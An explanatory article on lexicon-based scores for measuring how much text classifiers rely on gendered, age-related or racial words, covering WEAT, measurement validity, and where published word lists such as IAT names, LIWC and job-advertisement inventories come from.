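# Using word lists to measure how much a text classifier relies on gendered, age-related or racial words, and what such measures show

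## What a lexicon-based reliance score is

A lexicon-based reliance score estimates how strongly a text classifier's decisions depend on words from a fixed list. The list usually represents a social category such as gender, age or race, and might include words like "she", "elderly" or "Asian". Researchers use these scores to look for bias. For example, if a program that sorts job applications gives a lot of weight to the word "she", that seems a reason for concern. Concluding from a score that a classifier is biased requires several further assumptions, and most of the difficulty is in justifying them.

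A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a few categories. A toxicity classifier labels online comments as toxic or not toxic, and an occupation classifier predicts a person's job from a short biography. The classifier normally calculates the probability that a text belongs to a category, such as 0.83 for toxic, and then applies a cutoff, often 0.5, to choose the label. Developers typically train the classifier on thousands of examples that people have labelled, and it learns whatever patterns help reproduce those labels, including patterns nobody intended.

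The program first splits the text into tokens. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) defines tokens as "roughly, words", which is close enough here, though many current models split rarer words into pieces. A lexicon is a fixed list of words chosen to represent a category. Many of the lists now in use come from psychology and sociolinguistics, where they served other purposes. A text's listed words are those that also appear in the lexicon.

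Lexicons can contain different kinds of words. Group-naming words, such as "woman" and "elderly", identify the group a person belongs to. Group-used words are words that members of a group use more often than other people do. Stereotype words, such as "nurturing", name traits or roles conventionally associated with a group. A classifier could rely heavily on one kind and hardly at all on another, so readers need to know which words are on the list to interpret a score.

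### The four parts of a score

Every reliance score needs a word list, a way of measuring each word's effect on the output, a rule for combining those effects into one number, and something to compare the number with. For example, in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied hate speech detection with a word list covering race (Black and white), gender (female and male) and religion (Christian, Muslim and Jewish). They took part of the list from Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan. They left out texts that refer to a group by a slur, because a slur can reasonably count as direct evidence that a comment is toxic.

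Wang and colleagues measured each word's effect with 16 variants of existing explanation methods. Each variant gives every token an importance score, which estimates its contribution to the prediction. Some methods delete the word and record how the probability changes, while others use the model's internal calculations. Explanation methods usually give each token one score, but Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, compute two. Roughly, one measures whether the prediction depends on the word being there, and the other measures whether the word is enough to produce the prediction whatever surrounds it. They found that different values of the two scores for identity terms were associated with different kinds of false alarm in hate speech detection.

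A text may contain several listed words, which is why a combining rule is necessary. For a text *x* and a class *c* such as "toxic", Wang and colleagues keep the importance score that is largest in absolute size:

reliance(*x*, *c*) = *a*ⱼ, where *j* is the listed word with the largest |*a*ⱼ|

They also tried the sum and the mean, with similar results. Another rule divides the importance of the listed words by the importance of all the words, which gives a share. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that such a ratio did worse than chance at ranking individual hiring decisions, although an earlier version of the same work had used the ratio as its definition of bias.

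A reliance score is meaningful only in comparison with another score. An auditor can compare scores for "she" and "he", or scores from different models, word lists or predictions. A score that works well for one of these comparisons won't necessarily work for the others. Wang and colleagues found that the better versions of their score identified biased predictions well, but that the scores were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models.

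### One sentence, worked through

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an occupation classifier chooses between "nurse" and "physician". Given the sentence "She looks after patients on a children's ward," it assigns "nurse" a probability of 0.80. A word's importance score is how much that probability drops when only that word is deleted from the sentence.

| Deleted word | Probability of "nurse" | Importance score |
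|---|---|---|
| She | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| patients | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| ward | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| children's | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| looks, after, on, a (each) | 0.79 | 0.01 |

With a lexicon of "she", "her", "woman" and so on, the sentence has only one listed word, so the maximum, the sum and the mean are all 0.12. The importance scores add up to 0.58, so the listed word's share of the total is 21%. A score of 0.12 is high or low only relative to other scores. If "she" averages 0.12 over a thousand biographies and "he" averages 0.03, the classifier relies more on the female pronoun. If another classifier averages 0.04 for "she" on the same biographies, it relies on the word less than the first one does.

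Replacing the word is different from deleting it. Suppose that "He looks after patients on a children's ward" gets 0.55 for "nurse". The change of 0.25 is about twice the deletion score. It is an example of individual unfairness, which is the change in a prediction when only the group in the text changes.

Even at 0.55, though, the label is still "nurse". In a second example biography, the classifier gives "nurse" 0.52, deleting "she" lowers that to 0.48, and the importance scores of all the words add up to 0.40. The pronoun's share is now only 10%, half of what it was in the first biography, but deleting it changes the label to "physician". Ranking by share puts the first biography on top, while an auditor of decisions would want to see the second. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* attributes the ratio's failure to this and recommends measuring influence by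 how far it shifts the decision.

### WEAT and word counts

Two other measures also use word lists, often the very same lists, and readers easily take them for reliance scores.

One is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. Caliskan and colleagues modelled it on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which infers people's mental associations from how fast they sort words or pictures. WEAT has no human subjects. It works on a word embedding, which represents each word as a vector, a long row of numbers, so that words with similar meanings get similar vectors. The test takes two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*. For each target word *w* it computes

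*s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) = mean of cos(*w*, *a*) over *A* − mean of cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*

where the cosine is a standard measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way. The effect size is the mean of *s* over *X* minus its mean over *Y*, divided by the standard deviation of *s* across all the target words. For male and female names with career and family words, Caliskan and colleagues got an effect size of 1.81, with the male names closer to career.

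This procedure does not classify texts, and the researchers said explicitly that they were not studying a decision-making task. They did give an example of how an association could turn into reliance. A crude program could rate film reviews by adding up how close each word's vector is to those of pleasant words. It would rate a review with a European-American name higher than the same review with an African-American name.

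In a real classifier, the link between bias in the embeddings and the classifier's behaviour is less direct. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), compared WEAT with differences in how well systems performed for different groups. They found positive correlations only in very restricted settings, and in many cases found no correlation or a negative one. Katô and Miyao, in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), suspected that mismatched word lists were the cause, since one of the WEAT lists set mathematics against the arts while the task was about occupations. When they drew new lists from the task data, the correlations were moderate to high for some measures and near zero for others. Matching the lists to the task helps, but a WEAT result remains weak evidence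 about how a classifier built on those embeddings behaves.

The other measure counts listed words in text that a model writes. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) counts the words for each group across everything a model generates and computes how far their distribution is from a reference distribution. If the reference is an even split between two genders, a model that mentioned only men would score 0.5, the maximum. The method is simple but rather imprecise. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), which searched chatbot answers for terms such as "he" and "ma'am", warns that a match may refer to a client, a relative or someone in a quotation.

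Here the listed words are in the model's output, whereas a reliance score concerns words in its input. A model could write "he" far more often than "she" and still classify a biography the same way whichever pronoun it contained. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026), an audit of AI-written messages aimed at different age groups, uses both measures. It finds the words that appear unusually often in each group's messages and then runs WEAT on them. It uses word lists throughout but doesn't measure how any classifier responds to a listed word.

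### Validity and reliability

We can't observe bias in a model directly, just as we can't observe intelligence in a person. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) therefore borrows from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures hidden traits, and separates the construct (what we want to know about) from its operationalization (the imperfect stand-in we can measure). *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) shows what can happen when people confuse the two. Some American healthcare programs looked for the patients with the greatest needs by predicting who would cost the most. But Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different past costs, partly because their access to care differed, and in one such model only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

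The standard terms for checking a measure, applied to reliance scores, are these:

- Construct validity is the extent to which a score measures the thing its users claim it measures.
- Content validity is the extent to which the score covers all the relevant parts of that thing and leaves out what is irrelevant, so a gender list made up only of pronouns would be doubtful.
- Convergent validity is agreement with other sound measures of the same thing.
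- Discriminant validity, which van der Wal and colleagues call divergent validity, is the absence of correlation with things the score should not track, such as the length of the text.
- Predictive validity is the ability to predict relevant outcomes that did not go into the score, such as which applicants a hiring system later rejects.
- Reliability is the extent to which the score stays the same when incidental choices change, for instance which of several synonyms made it onto the list.

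Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree. Van der Wal and colleagues write that it belongs to a particular interpretation in a particular context, not to the tool itself. The same reliance score might work well for finding odd predictions to check by hand but not for certifying that a classifier is fair.

Researchers check reliability much more often than validity, although a measure that gives consistent results can still measure the wrong thing. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 influential papers that propose computational measures of social concepts. Eleven gave solid evidence of reliability, one of convergent validity and one of predictive validity. None fully showed discriminant validity.

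### From a score to a verdict

Calling a model biased because of a high reliance score takes an inference with three premises:

1. The listed words stand for the group.
2. The score reflects what the model uses.
3. Using those words is unfair in this task.
4. So a high score shows that the model is biased.

Any of the premises can fail while the others hold. "Black" in "black coffee" matches a list of racial terms but has nothing to do with race. Importance scores can lack faithfulness, meaning that they do not reflect what the model uses. And some tasks require information about groups. Van der Wal and colleagues give the example of systems that detect heart conditions, which need to take a patient's sex and ethnicity into account.

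People also reason in the other direction, from a low score to a clean bill of health:

1. Information about the group reaches the model only through the listed words.
2. If the model used those words, the score would be high.
3. A model that makes no use of information about the group is fair.
4. So a low score shows that the model is fair.

A low reliance score is not enough to show that a classifier ignores gender, because unlisted words can also indicate gender. *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity* (2022) reports that "social", "architecture" and "cheated" carried information about gender in its datasets, as did "she", "her" and "woman". An ordinary gender lexicon would not include the first three, which are proxies for gender. A classifier may also make more mistakes on one group's texts than on another's (a group disparity) without relying on any listed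 word.

The premise that using the words is unfair needs an account of who is harmed and how, which research on language technology has often lacked. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in the field. About a third had no apparent ethical motivation, and 16% had only a vague motivation or none. Thirty papers cited the unfair allocation of things like jobs or credit as a reason for the work, and four proposed a technique to measure or reduce it. One paper quoted in the survey states that classifiers should go by the meaning of a sentence and not by identity words in it, such as "gay" or "black". This rule applies the unfairness premise to text classification in general, but it is far from obvious, since identity words are part of what a sentence means.

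The criticism has had less effect than its fame would suggest. In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) reviewed 189 papers from the previous ten years and found that 155 had no working definition of "bias". Of those 155, 94 had appeared in the last five years. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025) found a lower share among papers on cross-cultural bias, a quarter of which lacked a concrete definition. The difference may only reflect different standards for what counts as a definition.

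Blodgett and colleagues found that researchers used "racial bias" for at least three things: word vectors that place African-American names near unpleasant words, sentiment programs whose ratings change with the name in a sentence, and toxicity classifiers that rate tweets in African-American English as more offensive. A reliance score that uses a lexicon of first names is relevant to the sentiment programs. An auditor would learn almost nothing from it about the toxicity classifiers, because the people at risk are those who wrote the tweets, and the text may never name them.

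## Where the word lists come from

Many of the first names that researchers use to look for racial bias in language models come from a 1998 psychology experiment in which people sorted the names as fast as they could. Other lists come from dictionaries for counting words in diaries and essays, from research on job advertisements, and from studies of how people of different ages write on Facebook. The lists' original purposes explain much about which words they contain.

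### The Implicit Association Test

*Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the IAT as a way to measure associations without asking people about them. Participants press a left or right key to sort words that appear one at a time on a screen. In a version about gender and careers, the left key is for male names and career words, and the right key is for female names and family words. Later the names swap sides, and female names share a key with career words. If participants are faster before the swap, psychologists infer that they associate men with careers and women with family more than the reverse.

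The standard Implicit Association Test has seven blocks of trials, and in four of them names alternate with attribute words such as "office" or "wedding". The score comes mainly from the difference in sorting speed between the two ways of pairing the categories. If a word makes people hesitate, the delay makes its whole category look weakly associated with whatever shares its key. For this reason Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, make ease of sorting the main criterion for choosing words. They also recommend that the words for two contrasted categories differ in only one main respect, and that researchers test candidate words on the sorting task itself. The words don't have to be common, and three per category can be enough.

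These rules suit a test of reaction times, and they favour clear-cut examples. *Creating Implicit Measure Stimulus Sets Using a Multi-Step Piloting Method* describes the usual stimuli as prototypical members of a category, such as the names of common drinks to represent alcohol. A first name that Black and white Americans use about equally would be useless in an IAT about race, but many job applicants have such names. An auditor who borrows the list tests how a classifier responds to the most distinctive names.

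Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan used the IAT word lists almost unchanged when they built WEAT. In an early draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), they explain that they made up no lists of their own. They used several words for each concept because a word often has more than one meaning. They chose IATs about general social attitudes for which a word list existed, which ruled out tests that used pictures. Which social categories WEAT covered therefore depended partly on whether psychologists had tested them with words or pictures.

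The lists for gender, race and age that Caliskan and colleagues used are these:

| Category | Words | Original use |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | male, man, boy, brother, he, him, his, son; female, woman, girl, sister, she, her, hers, daughter | Online IAT on mathematics and the arts |
| Gender | brother, father, uncle, grandfather, son, he, his, him; sister, mother, aunt, grandmother, daughter, she, hers, her | Laboratory IAT on science and the arts |
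| Gender | John, Paul, Mike, Kevin, Steve, Greg, Jeff, Bill; Amy, Joan, Lisa, Sarah, Diana, Kate, Ann, Donna | Online IAT on career and family |
| Race | 50 European-American names, such as Heather and Todd; 50 African-American names, such as Latisha and Tyrone | The 1998 IAT experiment |
| Race | 18 names for each group, such as Emily and Brad; Lakisha and Jamal | Field experiment with job applications |
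| Age | Tiffany, Michelle, Cindy, Kristy, Brad, Eric, Joey, Billy; Ethel, Bernice, Gertrude, Agnes, Cecil, Wilbert, Mortimer, Edgar | Online IAT on attitudes to age |

The second list of names for race came from an experiment by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan, not from an IAT. They sent out nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the applicant's name, and the European-American names brought 50% more invitations to interview, which is direct evidence that the names on this list affected how real employers behaved.

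The online IATs have only eight words in each group, while the 1998 experiment had 50 names. According to the early draft of the WEAT paper, the online tests have to be short because it is harder to keep online participants attentive. Almost 39,000 people completed the online test on career and family, compared with 26 in the 1998 race experiment, but eight names are still very few to represent all women.

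The WEAT researchers dropped 18 of the 50 African-American names because those names were too rare in the web text they used. They then removed 18 European-American names, chosen at random rather than by rarity, to keep the lists equal.

The software toolkit WEFE supplies the WEAT lists under labels such as "ethnicity (black, white)", which can obscure what the lists contain. WEAT's only lists for race consist of first names, so a user who wants words like "Black" or "African-American" won't find them under that label.

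### Dictionaries, trait lists and job advertisements

LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) calculates the percentage of a text's words that fall into each of its categories. The 2007 edition had 64 categories, from articles and past-tense verbs to family and occupation. Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, give the example of a body category, with words such as "nose", "hips" and "skin". A psychologist can count these words to find out whether extraverts talk about the body more than introverts do. Human judges decide which common words belong in each category without knowing what text the program will be used on, so a word's category can be wrong for a particular text. For example, "crude" is a negative word in a student essay but not in a report on crude oil.

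The 2015 edition has one dictionary of words that refer to males, such as "boy", "his" and "dad", and another for females, such as "girl", "her" and "mom". They are meant to show how much a text is about men or women. This is close to what an auditor wants from a gender lexicon, and researchers have adapted the dictionaries. *Based on billions of words on the internet, PEOPLE = MEN* examined whether words like "person" are closer in meaning to words for men than to words for women. For this study, the researchers first removed dictionary words they considered too narrow, such as "aunt", and added synonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Six coders who did not know the hypothesis then rated how well each word fitted, from 1 to 9.

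No word scored below the midpoint, so the researchers kept them all. "Woman" and "he" scored the maximum of 9, while "fella" scored 5.33. The researchers also added missing counterparts, such as "schoolgirls" to match "schoolboys". The final list had 36 words for men and 38 for women. "Aunt" is in one of the WEAT lists, so researchers disagree about which words to include even when a word's gender is clear.

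Stereotype words leave far more room for disagreement. The same researchers took 538 adjectives for personality traits from earlier work and had three coders judge each one as stereotypical of men, of women or of neither. They gave an adjective a gender only if all three coders agreed, which they did for 145, or 27%. "Ambitious", "logical" and "brave" were labelled male, and "affectionate", "gossipy" and "sentimental" female. "Kind" and "patient" got no gender. The coders were reporting what people commonly believe about men and women, whether or not those beliefs are true.

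Researchers use similar lists to study which applicants a job advertisement attracts. Konnikov, Denier and colleagues (2022), in *BIAS Word inventory for work and employment diversity, (in)equality and inclusivity*, trace these lists back to the Bem Sex-Role Inventory of 1974, for which participants said which traits were desirable in men and which in women. Masculine lists tend to contain words for assertiveness, and feminine lists words for caring. Gaucher, Friesen and Kay published a widely used list for job advertisements in 2011. Konnikov and colleagues cite their work as part of the evidence that gendered wording can attract or deter applicants, and that this wording varies with how far men dominate an occupation.

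Konnikov and colleagues objected that these lists cover little besides gender and treat a word as having the same meaning everywhere. For their own BIAS Word Inventory, they started with real advertisements, 80 from Canada and 80 from Britain. Four specialists in labour-market inequality read 40 each and marked every word or phrase that might signal a preference for some kind of applicant. They sorted these into categories and discussed them until they agreed, then discarded words that occurred fewer than 20 times in a database of over 26 million advertisements.

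The inventory's list of psychological words classifies "caring", "polite" and "organized" as feminine and "confiden\*", "resilien\*" and "strong" as masculine, where the asterisk stands for any ending. The list deliberately leaves out words already in Bem's list or the 2011 one, so someone who uses it alone will miss some of the best-known gendered words. Other gender lists in the inventory deal with the duties of the job and with work and family. Phrases like "long hours" and "frequent trips" are included because research has identified such demands as barriers to women in male-dominated fields.

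Some entries cause problems for automatic word matching. The feminine entry "follow\*" also matches "the following qualifications". "Engag\*" is masculine while "engaged" is neutral, so the user has to decide which entry takes priority. The inventory also disagrees with the trait list described above. It classes "polite", "patient" and "creative" as feminine, but the three coders did not agree on a gender for any of them. "Persistent" and "tenacious" are neutral in the inventory, but the coders unanimously gave both to men. The judges had different instructions, so the specialists were thinking about advertisements and the coders about people in general.

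### Words that predict who is writing

Schwartz and colleagues wanted to find out which words different people use, without deciding on categories beforehand. They analysed 309 million words of Facebook posts, shared by about 75,000 volunteers, and kept the words and phrases that at least 1% of the volunteers had used. For each one, they ran a separate regression to estimate how closely its use was associated with the writer's gender after adjusting for age, or with age after adjusting for gender.

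Women wrote "excited" and "love you" more often, and men swore more and mentioned "xbox" more. "Homework" and "idk" (for "I don't know") were typical of 13- to 18-year-olds, and "at work" and "new job" of people from 23 to 29. Use of "we" rose steadily after age 22, while use of "I" fell across all ages. The researchers also ran LIWC on the posts and found that articles ("a", "an" and "the") strongly predicted that a writer was male or older, although nobody choosing words by their meaning would have put "the" on a gender list.

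Finding such words takes a great many people. The researchers repeated the gender analysis with smaller random samples, and counted how many words and phrases still showed a reliable difference:

| People in the sample | Words and phrases with a reliable gender difference |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0 |
| 500 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 1,489 |
| 50,000 | 13,152 |

That analysis takes one word at a time. To guess a writer's age or gender, it is better to consider all the words together, because many of them carry the same information. People who write "hair" a lot also tend to write "brushing", "style" and "cut", and a method that gave each word full weight would count the same interest several times. Sap, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Developing Age and Gender Predictive Lexica over Social Media*, therefore estimated all the weights at once from much the same Facebook data. Their lexicon gives each word a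 weight, and the score for a text is

score = *w*₀ + Σ *w*(word) × (number of times the word occurs ÷ total number of words)

where the sum runs over the words in the lexicon and *w*₀ is a constant. For age, the score is the predicted age in years. For gender, a score of zero or more means "female" and a negative score means "male".

For example, to predict age with invented weights, suppose that *w*₀ is 23, "homework" has a weight of −200 and "daughter" has a weight of 150. If a 100-word text contains "homework" twice, "daughter" once and no other words from the lexicon, the predicted age is 23 − 200 × 0.02 + 150 × 0.01, or 20.5.

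Sap and colleagues calculated the age weights with ridge regression, which finds weights that predict the known ages well but penalises large weights to avoid fitting chance patterns in the data. For gender they used a support vector classifier, which finds the weights that best separate two groups, with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. This penalty keeps the lexicon short, but it can also give zero weight to a word that women use much more than men if other words already supply the same information. The words with the largest weights are therefore good for prediction but not necessarily the most typical.

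The method works well when there is enough text. The version that WWBP's *Lexica* offers for download draws on about 97,000 users of Facebook, Blogger and Twitter. Sap and colleagues tested it on people whose posts they had not used to estimate the weights, and then tried it again with fewer posts from each person:

| Posts per person | Correlation of predicted and actual age | Gender correct |
|---|---|---|
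| All | 0.83 | 91.9% |
| 100 | 0.82 | 90.1% |
| 20 | 0.69 | 79.6% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 63.5% |
| 1 | 0.16 | 55.4% |

Always guessing "female" would have been more accurate than the lexicon given a single post, since 61.7% of the people in the main Facebook test sample were women. This matters for auditing because a toxicity classifier typically judges one comment at a time, and words that can identify a writer's gender over 200 posts are very weak evidence of it in any one post.

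When no large collection of authors is available, researchers can simply compare how often each word occurs in two bodies of text. Kiritchenko, Hipson and colleagues (2020), in *SOLO*, did this with tweets about solitude and loneliness. Their formula would work equally well for texts by two groups of people:

score(*w*) = log₂ (rate of *w* in the target texts ÷ rate of *w* in the comparison texts)

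A word that is four times as frequent in the target texts scores 2. They counted a word as strongly associated if it scored at least 1.5, which means it is about 2.8 times as frequent, and called this threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They also ignored words that occurred fewer than 25 times, since the ratio is unreliable for rare words. Unlike regression, the formula doesn't adjust for other variables. If the women in a collection are younger than the men, some of the words it picks out for women will be young people's words.

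### Group-naming, group-used and stereotype words

Someone who downloads a "gender lexicon" may get pronouns, words that women write more often, or adjectives that people associate with women. The table gives examples of each kind. Words with an asterisk are illustrations and do not come from the lists described above.

| | Group-naming words | Group-used words | Stereotype words |
|---|---|---|---|
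| Gender | she, woman, son; Lisa, Kevin | excited, husband (women); xbox, my wife (men) | affectionate, gossipy (women); logical, brave (men) |
| Age | elderly\*, teenager\*; Ethel, Tiffany | homework, idk (teenagers); new job (late twenties) | frail\*, forgetful\* (old people) |
| Race | Black, Asian; Lakisha, Todd | finna\*, meaning "about to" (African American English) | words for weapons and guilt (Black people) |

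First names are a borderline case because a name like "Lisa" only makes it very likely that the person is a woman, whereas "woman" has gender as part of its meaning, which Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, call lexical gender. Names are in the first column because both readers and programs use them to infer which group someone belongs to, but how strongly a name indicates a group varies, and it depends on the place. Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany. Caliskan and colleagues studied 50 names used by both men and women in the United States, such as Kelly and Terry, and found that the names' vectors reflected the share of people with each name who were women, with a correlation of 0.84.

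Stereotype words and group-used words can also be hard to tell apart, since people have stereotypes about how others write. In *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* (2014), thousands of online game players guessed Twitter users' gender and age from their tweets. More than 10% of the users did not write in the way the players associated with their sex. A word list based on the players' guesses would contain stereotype words, even if it appeared to show which words men and women use.

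The difference matters for a reliance score. For example, a program might read cover letters for a job managing building sites and decide whom to invite for interview. One letter contains the sentences "I am a woman with ten years' experience", "My husband and I moved here last year" and "Colleagues describe me as caring". If deleting any one of "woman", "husband" and "caring" raises the probability of an invitation by 0.10, the three words have the same importance score, but an auditor should draw different conclusions from them.

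A program that responds to the word "woman" is responding to the applicant's stated gender. The auditor can replace the word with "man" and see whether the probability goes up. If it does, the employer clearly needs to explain why.

"Husband" is harder to classify. A list of group-naming words would count it as male, along with "father" and "he". But Schwartz and colleagues found that women write it more often, so a list of group-used words would count it as female. The same score would look like a penalty for men with the first list and a penalty for women with the second. The program might instead mark down any letter that mentions the applicant's family. Replacing "husband" with "wife" and then "partner" in the same sentence would help to distinguish these explanations.

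Anyone can be caring, and a man who used the word "caring" would lose the same 0.10. The program may well undervalue a quality that people associate with women, but this would reduce women's chances only if female applicants used the word more often than male applicants, and a stereotype list doesn't show whether they do. The job also matters, since most people would want the program to give credit for "caring" if the post were in a hospice.

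### Thinner lists for age and race

Word lists work much better for gender than for age or race, partly because of English grammar. A biography has "he" or "she" in almost every other sentence, so even a list of a few pronouns will match something in nearly every text. English has no pronouns for age or race. A list with "elderly", "Black" and "Asian" will match nothing in most biographies, so an auditor has to rely on names or go without a score.

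For age, WEAT has only the 16 names in the table above. They come from a 2002 article, and someone who was 20 then is 44 now. The age test was the only one that Caliskan and colleagues failed to reproduce with a second word embedding. They suggested that this was because the names were few and rarely occurred in the text. Age also often appears in text as a number. An employer can infer a good deal about an applicant's age from "Class of 1979" or "forty years' experience", but no ordinary lexicon would pick up either phrase.

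The social-media lists cover old age poorly. Schwartz and colleagues left out everyone aged 65 or over because there were too few of them, and the average age of the rest was 23. Their oldest group runs from 30 to 65, so the "older" words in such a lexicon come largely from people of working age. Sap and colleagues used the same age limit. Their age predictions were off by an average of 3.4 years for a random sample of Facebook users, but by about 7 years for a sample with equal numbers in nearly every age band from 13 to 60.

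Lists of traits usually contrast two groups, which works less well for age than for gender, since most researchers treat gender as binary. *Who Gets Which Message?* divides adults into four age groups and compares each with the other three combined, so a word can be typical of people aged 45 to 64 without being typical of the over-65s.

Race is less neglected than age, at least in IAT research. To test chatbots, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, collected IAT material on 21 stereotypes. Nine concern race and four concern gender, while age appears once, under health. The material on race includes Arab, Asian and Hispanic names as well as the word "black", so it goes well beyond WEAT's two groups. The stereotype words for race in the table come from this material's words for weapons and guilt.

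Research on job advertisements offers fewer word lists. For gender, Konnikov and colleagues could build on Bem's list and the 2011 list, but they describe their analysis of wording related to race, ethnicity and citizenship as "entirely novel". They sorted these words by whether the wording promotes or hinders diversity. For example, they included "soft" skills because studies in Canada had found that employers' demand for such skills can keep immigrants out of jobs. This sorting is useful for improving an advertisement, but it doesn't supply a list of words that people associate with immigrants, so a reliance score based on it would not measure reliance on an ethnic stereotype.

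For race, the biggest gap in the word lists is words that members of a group tend to use. Schwartz and colleagues analysed their volunteers' gender, age and five personality traits, but not race, and the lexica of Sap and colleagues cover only age and gender. Linguists have described African American English in detail, but much of what distinguishes it is grammar. For example, "he be working" means that he works regularly. A lexicon of single words cannot capture this use of "be", because all English speakers use the word.

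## Whether the lists stand for the groups

A high reliance score for a list of African-American first names is evidence about race only if those names stand for Black people in the texts the classifier reads. Researchers often don't check this because psychologists have already used the list, but that earlier use doesn't show what the names stand for in the classifier's texts.

### The argument from borrowed validity

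1. Psychologists showed that these words represent the group in the Implicit Association Test.
2. Words that represent a group in one setting also represent it in others.
3. So these words represent the group in the texts that the classifier reads.

The second step fails when a change of purpose, text or period changes what the words indicate.

In an IAT about race, participants are told that one key is for African-American names, so they only have to decide which of two keys fits "Jasmine" better. The test can work even if most women called Jasmine are not Black. A classifier gets no such instructions. WEAT took "Jasmine" from the 1998 experiment's list of African-American names, but *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) found in New York birth records from 1994 to 2012 that Black mothers were not the largest group among mothers who chose it. An auditor who runs the 1998 list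 on the résumés of people born in those years will count many women who aren't Black as Black.

The kind of text matters too. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, applied the WEAT lists to 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. For each area they measured how much closer white names were to pleasant words than Black names were. This measure correlated with residents' average scores on a race IAT (0.23), but the association fell to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for how often the Black names occurred relative to the white ones.

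The proposed explanation is that word embeddings tend to place rare words near negative ones, and Black names are rare in tweets from places where few Black people live, so the lists mostly measured how rare the names were. Areas where surveys found more racial resentment had lower anti-Black scores on WEAT, which had already suggested a problem.

Reusing lists is still worthwhile because it makes studies comparable. If two teams test two models with different lists, nobody can tell whether a difference in the results comes from the models or the lists. A flawed list that everyone uses may therefore be more informative than several better lists that each appear in only one paper.

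This works only if the flaws affect everything in the comparison equally, and they often don't. In the Twitter study, the same names were common in some cities and rare in others, which spoiled the comparison between cities. Models also differ in how they split names into tokens. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, note that the language model BERT treats "Nancy" as one token, while RoBERTa and GPT-2 split it into "N" and "ancy". They also found that the number of tokens in a name affects how a model responds to it, so a fixed list of names isn't quite the same test for each model.

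Reusing name lists also makes a finding look better supported than it is. Gaddis found 89 studies that tested for racial discrimination by sending out applications or enquiries under different names. Of these, 37.5% reused names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment or from one popular list. When those studies agree, it may be partly because they used the same names.

An auditor can use a standard list to compare models and a second list, suited to the texts being examined, to draw conclusions about a group. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) recommends using the examined texts to help build lists, and accepts only words that represent the group "clearly and unambiguously".

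### Published lists compared

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias and traced where the lists came from. Many of the papers used several sources, so the counts of papers per source add up to more than 18.

| Source of the words | Papers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The texts under study | 7 | Unsuitable words get in without a manual check |
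| Earlier research on bias | 7 | The words may be rarer, or mean something else, in new texts |
| Psychology and other social sciences | 6 | Researchers assume that someone else has done the checking |
| The researchers' own choice | 5 | The researchers' own biases |
| Dictionaries and similar resources | 3 | Checks made for one subject may not hold for another |
| Online crowd workers | 2 | Popular stereotypes become part of the list |
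| Government population data | 2 | Mostly American data and crude categories |

Some of the lists already contain the associations they are used to test for. One for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", so a researcher who uses it to test whether a text associates women with housework is partly comparing words for women with other words for women. A list for ugliness includes "wrinkled", which builds a stereotype about old people into the measure.

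Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar who wants to know whether book reviewers portray women more negatively in some genres than in others, to see how much the choice of list matters. They trained word embeddings on reviews of romances and on reviews of history and biography, then measured how close each of six published lists of female words was to a set of unpleasant words. The results were consistent across lists for romance but varied widely for history and biography, so the scholar would find either no difference between the genres or a large one, depending on the list.

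Part of this disagreement is unsurprising. One of the six lists consists of stereotype words such as "nanny", "nurse" and "socialite", so there is little reason to expect it to give the same results as a list of pronouns. Another includes "widow" and "witch", which have unpleasant associations of their own.

Antoniak and Mimno also tested whether pairs of lists that are supposed to represent different groups are distinguishable at all. They used the two lists to define a direction in the embedding, ranked the whole vocabulary along it, and calculated how far apart the average ranks of the two lists were. The resulting measure, coherence, runs from 0 to 1. These are some of the results for an embedding trained on Wikipedia articles:

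| Pair of lists | Coherence |
|---|---|
| Career words and family words | 0.933 |
| "Asian" words and "Caucasian" words | 0.910 |
| Female and male pronouns and relatives | 0.909 |
| Asian surnames and Chinese surnames | 0.110 |
| Black surnames and white surnames | 0.050 |

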